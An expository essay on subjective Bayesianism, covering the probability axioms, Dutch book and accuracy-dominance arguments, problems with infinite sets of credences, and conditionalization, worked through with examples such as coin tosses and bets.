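# Subjective Bayesianism: its coherence norms and whether they guarantee learning from experience

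## Credences, priors and the subjective Bayesian claim

Subjective Bayesianism is a theory of rational degrees of belief. A traveller, for example, may be nearly sure that the last train will run and rather doubtful that it will run on time. According to subjective Bayesians, a person's degrees of belief at the start of an inquiry are rational as long as they are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The person must then revise them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Beyond that, people may start where they like. The name comes from Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on probability appeared in 1763, but the position took its modern shape in the twentieth century. Critics have long complained that this freedom over starting points lets a person begin with absurd opinions and keep them despite any amount of experience. Whether they are right depends on what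 coherence requires and what counts as learning.

### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes a proposition, where 1 is certainty that it is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. The probability axioms require that no credence be negative, that a logical truth get credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" equal the sum of the credences in A and in B whenever A and B cannot both be true. Someone with credence 0.2 in rain tomorrow must therefore have credence 0.8 in no rain.

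Suppose a gambler picks up a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides, and has credence 0.2 that it is two-headed and 0.8 that it is fair. These are part of the gambler's prior, the credences held before the evidence under discussion arrives. The gambler also has conditional credences, which are credences on a supposition. The credence in heads is 1 supposing the coin is two-headed and 0.5 supposing it is fair. The gambler's overall credence in heads on the next toss is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

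The ratio formula connects conditional credences with ordinary ones:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is above 0.

Here Cr(H | E) is the credence in a hypothesis H given evidence E. The gambler's credence that the coin is two-headed *and* lands heads is 0.2, so the credence that it is two-headed given heads is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Most Bayesians add a rule for changing credences over time, conditionalization, under which someone who learns exactly E should set their new credence in H to their old credence in H given E. If the coin lands heads, the gambler's credence in "two-headed" rises from 0.2 to one third. This new value, the posterior, serves as the prior for the next toss, and a second head would raise it to one half.

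Bayes' theorem follows from the ratio formula by a line of algebra:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E).

With the gambler's numbers this is 1 × 0.2 / 0.6, again one third. The theorem is useful because people often find it easier to judge how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true than how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Nobody disputes the theorem, and accepting it does not make someone a Bayesian. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out, the core of the position is a pair of norms, which are to obey the probability axioms and to update by conditionalization.

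The problem comes from the term Cr(H) on the right-hand side. A second gambler who began with credence 0.02 in "two-headed" would see the same toss, apply the same rule correctly, and finish at about 0.04. The two gamblers differ only in their priors, and neither the theorem nor conditionalization settles which prior was better.

### The thesis and its defenders

In *Accuracy and Infinity*, Kelley and Neth describe subjective Bayesianism as the view that a prior is rationally permissible if and only if it is coherent. Nearly all Bayesians accept that coherence is necessary. Subjective Bayesians differ in holding that it is also sufficient.

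Credences are coherent when they fit together, which requires at least that they obey the probability axioms. Real people have no opinion about many propositions, so Kelley and Neth call credences coherent when someone could extend them to a full set that satisfies the axioms. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives the example of someone who has credence 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B, but no opinion about "A and B". That is allowed, but any credence this person does adopt in "A and B" must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. If A and B turn out to be incompatible, the person must change at least one of the original two credences.

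The thesis permits very different credences about a single coin toss. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, lists some assignments to heads and tails that satisfy the axioms: 1 and 0, 0 and 1, a half each, one third and two thirds. Weisberg finds this hard to accept, because someone who is convinced, for no reason they can give, that the coin will land heads "seems completely unreasonable", and having no confidence in tails does little to make them more reasonable.

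Jeffrey answers the charge that anything goes by comparing opinions to clothes. No law forbids wearing chain mail on city buses, but few people wear it, because people dress as they think fits the occasion. Likewise, people form the opinions that strike them as right, and could hardly adopt opinions for no reason if they tried. This is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't answer the normative objection. If the subjective Bayesian thesis is true, the rare person who holds a bizarre but coherent prior has made no mistake in holding it.

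The thesis has had several defenders, who held different versions of it. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey laid much of the foundation in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He measured credence by how far a person is prepared to act on a belief, and argued that anyone whose credences break the probability axioms is open to bets that lose whatever happens. But he also wanted to judge habits of forming opinions by how well they lead to the truth, which goes beyond coherence, so he is better described as a forerunner of the thesis than as a strict adherent.

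The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti was a pure subjectivist. In his view, objective probabilities do not exist, and a probability is somebody's actual degree of belief. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, de Finetti (1951) wrote that opinions about probability are not "uniquely determined and justifiable", and he gave up the search for a single rational standard that would fix them. But the statistician Philip Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, stresses that "subjective" did not mean "anything goes" to de Finetti, who expected people to take full account of what they know. On this reading, de Finetti recommended care in forming a prior, but coherence does not enforce it.

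Leonard Savage, an American statistician, reached a similar position through the theory of choice. He showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among actions obey certain axioms can be represented as having a single probability function. Jeffrey thought this was too definite, and let a state of belief correspond to a set of probability functions. He also did not accept conditionalization as the universal rule for changing credences, because he thought experience often shifts them without making us certain of any proposition we can state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) among the sources of subjective Bayesianism. Van Fraassen opposed favouring hypotheses for explaining well, but he proposed a norm beyond the probability axioms, that we should defer to our own future credences in setting our present ones.

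Objective Bayesians accept coherence but hold that a prior should also be free from bias. They usually spell this out with the principle of indifference, which says that an agent with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal credence. If you know only that a die is symmetrical, a subjective Bayesian would say that you *may* have credence 1/6 in a six, while an objective Bayesian would say that you *ought* to. De Finetti argued that an even spread of credence is itself a definite opinion, as specific as any other, and not the absence of one. Not knowing the temperature, he pointed out, is different from believing that it is zero degrees, and zero is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. The two camps can agree that people with different evidence should often have different credences. They disagree about people who share all their evidence, but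 even there the division is not sharp, since many objective Bayesians stop short of claiming that each body of evidence permits exactly one set of credences.

### What coherence includes

Subjective Bayesianism makes coherence the only test of a prior, so the strength of the thesis depends on what counts as coherence. Weisberg describes a continuum from subjective to objective views. At the subjective end, the probability axioms alone permit an enormous range of priors. Each further rule excludes some of them and moves the theory towards the objective end, where a single prior remains.

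Three candidates for addition matter most:

- Regularity requires credence above 0 in every proposition that could be true. It excludes the person who gives heads credence 1 and tails 0 before the coin has left anyone's hand.
- Countable additivity extends the addition rule from finite lists of incompatible propositions to infinite ones. It excludes the person who thinks that a lottery with infinitely many tickets is fair, gives each ticket credence 0 of winning, and is certain that some ticket will win. De Finetti and Savage both refused to make this a requirement.
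- Deference to chance requires, roughly, that someone who is certain that the objective chance of heads is 1/2, and has no inside information about the toss, have credence 1/2 in heads. The bare axioms permit this person a credence of 0.9.

A subjective Bayesian who wants to guarantee that rational agents learn has a motive to add requirements to coherence, since stricter requirements leave fewer priors that might prevent learning. But anyone who adds regularity, for example, has to show that a person who violates it has opinions that conflict with one another. If the person is merely dogmatic, the new rule is a substantive demand on priors, of the kind that objective Bayesians make, even if it is called a coherence requirement.

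A prior also cannot guarantee learning by itself. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, describes a very liberal position that requires only coherence at each moment, so a person could switch from one coherent set of opinions to a quite different one on hearing minor news. Any guarantee of learning therefore has to rest on the prior together with a rule for changing it.

### Four senses of learning

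"Learning from experience" covers several achievements, and an agent can manage some of them without the others.

Most people think of learning from experience first as *expecting observed patterns to continue*. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, one becomes more confident that the next will be black. Deductive logic does not require this, because, as Eagle says, it is coherent to suppose that the future will be quite unlike the past. Conditionalization does not determine whether confidence rises or falls, either. Let E be "the first hundred ravens are black" and H "the next one is black", and take an agent with credence 0.2 in E and 0.5 in H. The probability axioms allow the agent's credence in "E and H" to be either 0.15 or 0.05. If it is 0.15, seeing the hundred black ravens raises the credence in H to 0.75, and if it is 0.05, the same observation lowers it to 0.25.

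An agent's credence in a hypothesis *converges to the truth* if, as the evidence grows without limit, it tends to 1 when the hypothesis is true and to 0 when it is false. Expecting patterns to continue does not always bring an agent closer to the truth, because some patterns stop. If the first hundred ravens are black and the hundred-and-first is white, an agent who grew more confident that the hundred-and-first would be black was moving away from the truth about that bird.

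*Coming to agree with others* concerns two agents, whose opinions merge if the differences between their posteriors shrink as they share more evidence. De Finetti emphasized that, under mild restrictions on the priors, people's differing conclusions draw closer together as their experience widens. Some subjective Bayesians use this merging to explain scientific objectivity, which on their view does not require people to start with the same opinion, provided that evidence brings them together. But agreement does not prove accuracy, since two people who share a prior and all their evidence agree from the start, even if both are wrong.

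The remaining sense concerns time. An agent whose credence in the true hypothesis stays below 0.01 for the first billion observations and only then begins to climb towards 1 satisfies the definition of convergence, but has learned nothing useful. Weisberg makes the familiar complaint that a guarantee that takes effect only at infinity is of no interest to actual people, who live finite lives. So for each of the other achievements, one can ask whether the agent manages it *in usable time*, meaning within a number of observations that someone could actually make.

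### Ann, Ben and Cleo

Suppose three agents are about to watch a coin being tossed endlessly. They will see the same results and differ only in their priors.

Ann thinks that the coin has some fixed bias, an objective chance of landing heads on each toss, and that the tosses are independent of one another given the bias. She has no idea what the bias is and spreads her credence evenly over all values from 0 to 1, so her credence that the bias lies in a given interval is the length of that interval. For example, her credence is 0.1 that the bias lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.5 that it is below one half. Someone who shares de Finetti's doubts about objective chance can keep all of Ann's credences about the tosses and drop the talk of an unknown bias. Jeffrey explains that the weighted average of the possible chances can simply *be* the agent's credence.

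Ben is certain that the tosses are independent and that the chance of heads is 1/2 each time. So his credence in any particular sequence of n results is (1/2)^n, whether the sequence is all heads or a mix of heads and tails.

Cleo has a peculiar conviction. She gives credence 0.9 to one complete infinite sequence of results, or data stream: a hundred heads, then tails for ever. The remaining 0.1 goes to Ann's view. For any proposition A about the tosses, then,

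Cleo's credence in A = 0.9 × s + 0.1 × (Ann's credence in A),

where s is 1 if A is true of that special stream and 0 if it is false.

Before the first toss, their credences are as follows. Ann averages over the possible biases, which gives her a credence of 1/(n + 1) that the first n tosses all land heads.

| | First toss heads | First two tosses heads | First hundred tosses heads |
|---|---|---|---|
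| Ann | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0099 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.25 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Cleo | 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.901 |

Ann and Ben agree about the first toss but disagree about the first two taken together, because Ann thinks the results may reveal something about the coin and Ben is sure they cannot.

Ann, Ben and Cleo are all coherent. Ben's credences are those of a standard probability model, and Ann's are an average of such models. Cleo's are a weighted average of Ann's and those of someone certain of the special stream, and such averaging never breaks the axioms. Requiring countable additivity as well would not exclude any of them. Most people will feel that something is wrong with Cleo's credences, and perhaps with Ben's. A subjective Bayesian who shares this feeling must either find a further requirement of coherence that one of them breaks or show that observing the tosses will correct their credences.

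## Why credences must obey the probability axioms

Probabilism is the norm that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability. The three axioms are non-negativity (no credence is below 0), normalization (a logical truth gets credence 1) and finite additivity (the credences in two incompatible propositions add up to the credence in "one or the other"). Probabilism is the least that coherence can require, but it still needs an argument, since plenty of people have credences that break the axioms and come to no obvious harm.

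Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, motivates the axioms with the throw of a die. If 0 stands for the least possible confidence, nothing can get less than 0 (non-negativity). Some side must come up, so "one of the six sides" gets the maximum, set by convention at 1 (normalization). The die cannot show both a one and a two, so confidence in "one or two" should be the sum of the confidence in each (additivity). Non-negativity and normalization do little more than fix a scale, except that normalization also requires maximum confidence in every logical truth. Additivity is harder to defend. Together with normalization, it implies that the credences in A and in not-A sum to 1.

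The standard version of probabilism also requires an agent to have a credence in every proposition she could build out of others. Anyone with credences in A and in B, for example, must have one in "A and B" too. This requirement has little to do with whether her opinions fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates the standard version from the weaker one that Jeffrey's example illustrated, which allows gaps as long as the agent could fill them coherently. De Finetti thought that the betting argument for probabilism supports only the weaker version, since a person may have no disposition to bet on a proposition at all.

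### The Dutch book argument

Suppose Dora has credence 0.75 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.30 that it will not. These sum to 1.05, so she breaks the axioms. The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti, finds fault with her by connecting credences to prices. Someone with credence 0.75 in a proposition should find it acceptable to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Dora should therefore be willing to buy both of these bets:

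| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 bet on rain, bought for $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| $100 bet on no rain, bought for $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

She pays $105 for two bets that together are certain to return $100. If her credences summed to less than 1, a bookmaker would buy the bets from her instead of selling them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes, for each axiom, bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who violates it. Someone with credence 0.9 in a logical truth should be willing to sell a $100 bet on it for $90, and is then certain to lose $10. Someone with a credence below 0 should pay another person to take a bet that can only cost the payer more. For additivity, the example is someone with credence 0.2 in each of two incompatible results but only 0.3 in "one or the other". This person should buy separate $100 bets on the two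 results for $40 altogether and sell a $100 bet on "one or the other" for $30. They owe whatever they win on the first two bets to the buyer of the third, so they lose $10 in every case.

If everyone were exposed to a sure loss, Dora's would be no special objection to her. The argument therefore needs a converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955. If an agent's credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at the matching prices guarantees a loss. This is because each bet has an expected value of zero by the agent's credences, meaning that its possible gains and losses cancel out when weighted by those credences. A finite set of such bets also has an expected value of zero, so it cannot lose money in every case.

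The converse theorem covers only finite sets of bets. With infinitely many bets, or bets at different times, a bookmaker can exploit some agents who obey all three axioms, and Bayesians have used such cases to argue for further norms. Anyone who appeals to the theorem therefore needs to explain why being exploitable in these other ways doesn't make an agent irrational.

### Bets and beliefs

The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that the argument can be reversed. If Dora will trade at her prices in either direction, someone could also buy both bets from her for $105 and give her a sure gain of $5. This "Czech book" seems to be as strong a reason for incoherence as the Dutch book is against it. Hájek responds by assuming that agents accept bets they consider favourable as well as bets they consider exactly fair. Under this assumption, only incoherent agents are open to sure losses, but coherent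 agents can have sure gains too. For example, a person with credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would buy the bets for $70 and $20 and gain $10 whatever happens.

Betting is harder to defend as a measure of belief. A person who hates the anxiety of gambling may be nearly certain of rain and still refuse a cheap bet on it. Small stakes reduce the anxiety, but Ramsey saw that people may not bother with trifles. Even willing gamblers may accept each of two bets and reject the pair. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has four dollars and needs two for the bus. They might risk two dollars on either of two bets but not on both, because if they lost both they would have to walk home. This matters particularly for additivity, because the Dutch book against someone who violates it combines several bets. The usual reply is to state the prizes in units of utility, a measure of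 how much the agent values the outcomes, instead of dollars. But then the argument has to assume that the values of separate bets add up.

Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that the link between credences and prices already assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove. If Dora multiplies the $100 prize by her credence in rain, the bet on rain is worth $75, which is its price. But she could instead weigh the net results, a gain of $25 with credence 0.75 and a loss of $75 with credence 0.30. The total is then $18.75 − $22.50, or −$3.75, so she should turn the bet down. The two calculations always agree for someone whose credences in A and not-A sum to 1. For Dora they disagree, and a bookmaker can exploit her only if she uses the first.

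This weakens the claim that Dora will lose money, but it supports a different reading of the argument, which Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed. Ramsey wrote that the choices of a person who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Dora values the same bet at two different amounts depending on how she describes it. On this reading, the sure loss only illustrates that inconsistency, which would exist even without a bookmaker.

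Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, agrees with this reading of the argument but still finds the argument insufficient. Probabilism is a norm for belief, whereas the inconsistency lies in Dora's valuations of bets, so it remains unclear what is wrong with her opinion about the weather. David Christensen tried to show that incoherent credences are themselves defective by considering a simple agent who values only money, and values each dollar equally. In such an agent, incoherent credences would sanction bets that are sure to lose, and Christensen inferred that the credences are defective in everyone. The inference is doubtful because the loss comes from the credences together with the simple agent's preferences, and the same credences might do no harm alongside other preferences.

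### The accuracy argument

Joyce's alternative leaves bets out altogether. Count truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and treat a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is more accurate the closer it comes. A popular measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. It adds up the squared distances between credences and truth values, so a lower score is better. Compare Dora with someone who has credence 0.725 in rain and 0.275 in no rain:

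| | Score if it rains | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Dora (0.75, 0.30) | 0.0625 + 0.09 = 0.1525 | 0.5625 + 0.49 = 1.0525 |
| Coherent rival (0.725, 0.275) | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The rival's credences are more accurate than Dora's by 0.00125 whatever the weather, so they accuracy-dominate hers. Dora can work this out without learning anything about tomorrow.

In general, if an agent has credence p in A and q in not-A, the rival's credence in A is [p + (1 − q)]/2, and not-A gets the remainder. Each pair of credences can be plotted as a point on a graph. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the two possible truths, and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. Dora's point lies slightly off the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.725, 0.275), and a step from Dora's point to this one meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the step brings her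 closer to both ends of the line. Someone already on the line can't get closer to both, since any change that brings them closer to one end takes them further from the other.

De Finetti proved this for squared distances and any finite number of propositions, though still in terms of money. In a game that he and Savage devised, a player receives a dollar, reports a number for each proposition, and pays back a penalty based on the squared distances from the truth. If the numbers are incoherent, the player could have reported others that would have lowered the penalty in every possible case. Joyce reinterpreted the penalty as inaccuracy and, instead of stipulating squares, argued for conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves a version for all continuous proper scores. A score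 is proper if someone with credence p in a proposition expects to do best by reporting p and no other number. For any such score and finitely many propositions, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set.

The dominance argument depends on how inaccuracy is scored. If we add up plain distances instead of squared ones, Dora and her coherent rival both score 0.55 if it rains and 1.45 if it does not. No pair of credences in A and not-A can dominate another on this measure, because the two possible scores always sum to 2. With three exclusive possibilities, a credence of one third in each scores 4/3 whichever is true, while the incoherent assignment of 0 to all three scores only 1. Measuring inaccuracy by plain distance therefore yields a dominance argument against some coherent credences.

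Plain distance is not a proper score. As Predd and colleagues show, a person with credence 0.6 who reports 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48 under it, and could lower this to 0.47 by reporting 0.65. Under the squared measure, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425. Joyce excludes plain distance differently, by requiring that a set of credences halfway between two different but equally inaccurate sets be more accurate than either. The rationale is that if a change in one's credences does not improve their accuracy, a change twice as large in the same direction should not improve it either. This has some appeal, but a defender of plain distance could reasonably ask why the halfway point must be strictly better rather than just as good.

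In 2009 Joyce argued for proper scores directly. He claimed that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some possible body of evidence. A measure is therefore bad if it would give someone with those credences a reason to switch to others. A subjective Bayesian can hardly use this argument unchanged, because on the subjective view evidence alone does not determine a single set of credences.

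Suppose we settle on the Brier score. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson objected that an agent may have good evidence for credences that a rival dominates. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), someone knows that the chance of heads is 0.7 and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that dominates these gives heads a value other than 0.7, so the agent would have to give up a credence that matches the evidence to gain accuracy. But anyone who knows the chance of heads can work out that the chance of tails is 0.3, so the evidence already seems to count against the 0.6, and the example is less damaging than it looks.

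Some defenders restrict the argument because of a stranger case, in which a mind-reader controls whether X is true. If you have credence 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, the mind-reader makes X true. If you have any other credences, the mind-reader makes X false when your credence in X is above 0.5 and true otherwise. Some coherent pair would be more accurate than (0.8, 0.1) if the facts did not change, but adopting it changes them. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept that the incoherent credences are the right ones here. They hold that dominance rules out a set of credences only where having those credences does not affect what is true. The argument still applies in cases like Dora's.

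### Uncertainty about logic

Both arguments imply that anyone who is less than certain of a logical truth is irrational. But a mathematician who knows only that an intricate formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction might sensibly have credence 0.5 in it. If it is a logical truth, a bookmaker can buy a bet from the mathematician for $50 that pays $100 if the formula is true, and be sure to collect. Credence 1 would then also be more accurate than 0.5 in every logically possible case. Yet nobody would think the mathematician more rational for becoming certain of the formula by guessing.

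One reply is that probabilism describes an ideal, and that people can have reason to approach an ideal they cannot reach. This reply requires that people can be nearer to or further from coherence, and the geometry of the accuracy argument supplies a way to compare them. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures incoherence as the distance, suitably defined, from a set of credences to the nearest coherent set. Using squared distance, Dora's incoherence is 0.00125. Someone with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in not-A has an incoherence of 0.02, sixteen times as much. But a person can be close to coherence and still be unreasonable, and the guessing mathematician moves closer to coherence only by luck.

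Another reply changes the range of cases. Pettigrew, following a suggestion by Ian Hacking, considers agents who know the laws of logic but not everything that follows from them. If one credence dominates another only when it is more accurate in every case the agent has not yet ruled out, then nothing dominates the mathematician's credence of 0.5. The resulting norm is weaker, since credences need only fit together as far as the agent has worked out the logical connections. That seems a fair demand to make of people, but the theorems about learning concern ideal agents, who have no such gaps in their logical knowledge.

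### Infinitely many credences

The accuracy theorem shows that every incoherent set of credences is accuracy-dominated by some other set, and that no coherent set is. Subjective Bayesians can therefore appeal to accuracy to require coherence, and accuracy gives them no reason to require anything more. But the theorem covers only finitely many propositions, and Kelley and Neth argue that beyond this limit, three claims that subjective Bayesians have reason to accept cannot all be true: that every coherent prior is permissible, that people may have credences in any propositions they like, and that it is irrational to have accuracy-dominated credences.

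Their first example is a lottery that draws one of the numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on without limit. An agent thinks the draw is fair and gives credence 0 to every proposition of the form "the number is at most N". These credences are coherent, but only finitely additive. Whatever number is drawn, infinitely many of these propositions are true, and each true one adds 1 to the agent's Brier score, so the score is infinite. A second agent is certain, for no reason, that the number is 5. If the number is 12, this dogmatist is wrong only about the seven propositions from "at most 5" to "at most 11", and so has a score of 7. The dogmatist's score is finite whatever number is drawn, so the dogmatist dominates the agent who thinks the draw is fair.

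Requiring countable additivity would exclude that prior, but it would not solve the problem. In the other example, the agent has credence 1/√(N + 1) in "the number is at least N". That is 1 for "at least 0", 0.5 for "at least 3" and 0.1 for "at least 99", and these credences extend to a countably additive probability function. Kelley and Neth imagine that the credences come from our best physical theory of how much energy a particle collision will release. If the true number is 12, then "at least 13", "at least 14" and all later propositions are false, and the penalties for them are 1/14, 1/15 and so on, which sum to infinity. The agent's score is infinite whatever the true number is, and the person who is certain of 5 dominates this agent too.

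Ben has a similar problem. His credence of 1/2 in heads adds 1/4 to his score on every toss, so his total score over an endless series is infinite on every data stream. Someone certain of one complete stream never scores worse than Ben, and scores better if the actual stream differs from it in only finitely many places.

One way out is to restrict the propositions about which people may have credences. Kelley (2023), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, proves that the coherent credences are again exactly the undominated ones for a countably infinite partition, which is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The physicist's coherent credences would escape domination if they covered only "the number is 0", "the number is 1" and so on. But it would be odd to forbid the physicist an opinion about "at least 3". Kelley and Neth add that priors reflect a person's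 epistemic standards, such as how averse they are to error, and that the same standards influence which questions the person has opinions about. A view that permits different priors should therefore also permit differences in which questions people have opinions about. Requiring opinions to cover negations, conjunctions and disjunctions as well makes matters worse. On many sets of propositions of this kind, unless a person is certain of every answer, their credences are weakly dominated, meaning that some rival is never less accurate and sometimes more accurate. Allowing only finitely many credences would avoid the trouble, but subjective Bayesians need infinitely many for their theorems about long-run convergence.

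Another response is to change the score. Sean Walsh proposed giving the propositions weights that shrink towards zero, which keeps the total finite and restores the match with coherence. Kelley and Neth prove that any measure that restores this match for all countably infinite sets must give up the idea that each credence counts equally, or even roughly equally, towards the total. Anyone who uses such a measure has to explain why accuracy about the millionth proposition on a list matters so much less than accuracy about the first. Alternatively, one could score only the credences in the individual possibilities. But this score would not penalize the incoherence of a person whose credences in "0" and "1" are coherent but whose credence in "0 or 1" is not their sum.

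The most promising response is to apply the dominance test only to finite parts of a person's credences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 2009 that credences over any set of propositions, finite or infinite, are coherent exactly when no rival dominates any finite part of them. Kelley and Neth reply that credences can be irrational as a whole even if each part is fine, and they see no reason why only finite parts should matter. The converse Dutch book theorem likewise protects coherent agents only against finite sets of bets. A subjective Bayesian who accepts this limit for bets has some reason to accept it for accuracy, but the limit still needs its own defence in both cases.

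The accuracy argument still applies to Dora despite the difficulty over infinite sets, because her incoherence involves just two propositions. But the difficulty does undermine the use of accuracy to show that coherence is *sufficient* for a rational prior over the endless data streams that Ann, Ben and Cleo are about to observe.

### What the axioms leave free

Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, exactly one of which is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, probabilism lets the agent assign them any non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the credence in every other proposition then follows by addition. With n possibilities, the agent can choose n − 1 of the numbers within those limits, and the last must bring the total to 1.

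Three tosses of a coin have eight possible sequences of results, so there are seven numbers to choose. Ann, Ben and Cleo choose as follows:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.925 |
| Three tails | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Each of the other six sequences | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.008 |

For a hundred tosses there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sequences, and almost as many free choices.

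These choices also determine the conditional credences. Given that the first two tosses land heads, Ann's credence in a third head is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. Ben's is 0.5 and Cleo's is about 0.99. Someone else could assign 0.01 to three heads, 0.24 to two heads followed by a tail, and 0.125 to each of the remaining six sequences. These numbers sum to 1, so they satisfy the axioms as well as Ann's do, but this person's credence in a third head after two is only 0.04.

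## How new evidence must change credences

Probabilism constrains credences at a single moment. Suppose Ann has credence 0.75 in a third head given that the first two tosses land heads. If she sees two heads and then adopts a credence of 0.04 in a third, her new credences can still satisfy the probability axioms. Conditionalization forbids this change because it requires her new credence to equal her earlier conditional credence, 0.75.

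Under the rule as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the agent lowers to 0 her credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes, then multiplies her remaining credences by the same factor so that they sum to 1. When Ann learns that the first two of three tosses landed heads, only two of the eight possible sequences remain. Her credence was 1/4 in three heads and 1/12 in two heads followed by a tail. These sum to 1/3, so she multiplies both by 3 and gets 3/4 and 1/4. Three heads is still three times as probable as the other sequence. The case for keeping this ratio is that the evidence is true in both sequences, so it gives Ann no reason to change her mind about which is more likely.

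Ann's expectation of a third head was therefore already implicit in her prior. The philosopher Colin Howson argued that because conditionalization only draws out such assumptions, it does not answer David Hume's doubts about reasoning from past to future. Moreover, once a possibility has credence 0 or 1, conditionalizing on evidence that had positive credence cannot change it.

Conditionalization can be a norm about plans or a norm about actual changes. As a norm about plans, it says that someone who is about to learn which of several propositions is true should plan to conditionalize on whichever one they learn. As a norm about actual changes, it says that someone who has learned exactly E must now have their old credences conditional on E. A person could make the right plan and then not follow it. The theorems about long-run learning concern the posteriors that agents actually reach, so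 planning to conditionalize is not enough for the theorems to apply.

### The betting argument

Gus has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight, and credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow given that it falls. But he plans to have credence 0.8 in rain if he learns that it has fallen. David Lewis devised a way to exploit such plans, which Paul Teller published in 1973. A bookmaker offers Gus three trades, each at a price that Gus considers fair at the time:

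- In the evening, Gus sells a $1 bet on rain for 60 cents. If the barometer does not fall, they call the bet off and Gus returns the 60 cents.
- Also in the evening, Gus pays 10 cents for a side bet that returns 20 cents if the barometer falls.
- In the morning, if the barometer has fallen, Gus buys a $1 bet on rain for 80 cents.

| | Falls, rain | Falls, no rain | Does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
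| Called-off bet, sold for 60¢ | −40¢ | +60¢ | 0 |
| Side bet, bought for 10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ | −10¢ |
| Later bet, bought for 80¢ | +20¢ | −80¢ | no bet |
| Total | −10¢ | −10¢ | −10¢ |

If the barometer falls, Gus sells a bet for 60 cents and buys it back for 80, and the side bet recovers only half of the 20-cent loss. If it does not fall, he loses the price of the side bet. Had he planned a credence below 0.6, the bookmaker would have reversed the two bets on rain but still sold him a side bet that pays if the barometer falls. Brian Skyrms proved a converse in 1987, that people who conditionalize avoid such losses.

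In the evening, the bookmaker must already know Gus's plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen saw in 1989 that this limits the argument. Suppose Gus has no plan and might end up with credence 0.8 or 0.4. If he ends up with 0.4, he can buy back for 40 cents the bet he sold for 60, and the bookmaker has chosen the wrong side. The argument therefore shows at most that people should not plan to depart from conditionalization, not that they need a plan or must carry one out.

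The theorems also assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Gallow emphasizes in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorems fail without this assumption, because people who conditionalize can then face sure losses too. Suppose a card is red, white or blue, you have credence 1/3 in each, and a truthful friend will tell you either that it is not red or that it is not blue. If you conditionalize on what you hear, your credence in white will rise to 1/2 either way. You would sell a $1 bet on white for 33 cents now and buy it back for 50 cents later, losing 17 cents whatever the card's color.

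A natural reply is that you also learn that your friend *chose to tell you* that the card is not red. If your friend picks at random between the two statements when the card is white, conditionalizing on this fuller evidence leaves your credence in white at 1/3, and the loss disappears. This reply seems right for the card, but it means that an agent can follow the rule safely only if she has opinions about how her evidence reaches her, as well as about its content.

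### The accuracy arguments

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replaced money with accuracy. They asked which plan an agent should expect to serve her best, judging by her own prior. Take the Brier score for Gus's credence in rain. If the barometer falls and he then has credence q in rain, his expected penalty, by his evening credences given a fall, is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q².

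This is 0.28 for his planned 0.8 and 0.24 for 0.6, and no value of q does better than 0.6. His plan for a barometer that does not fall does not affect the comparison. The result holds for every proper score, because anyone using such a score expects their own credences to do best, and Gus's credences given a fall weight the outcomes here. Peter Brown had proved a practical counterpart in 1976. Planning to conditionalize maximizes an agent's expected utility whatever choice she will face after the evidence arrives, and every other plan has lower expected utility for some choice.

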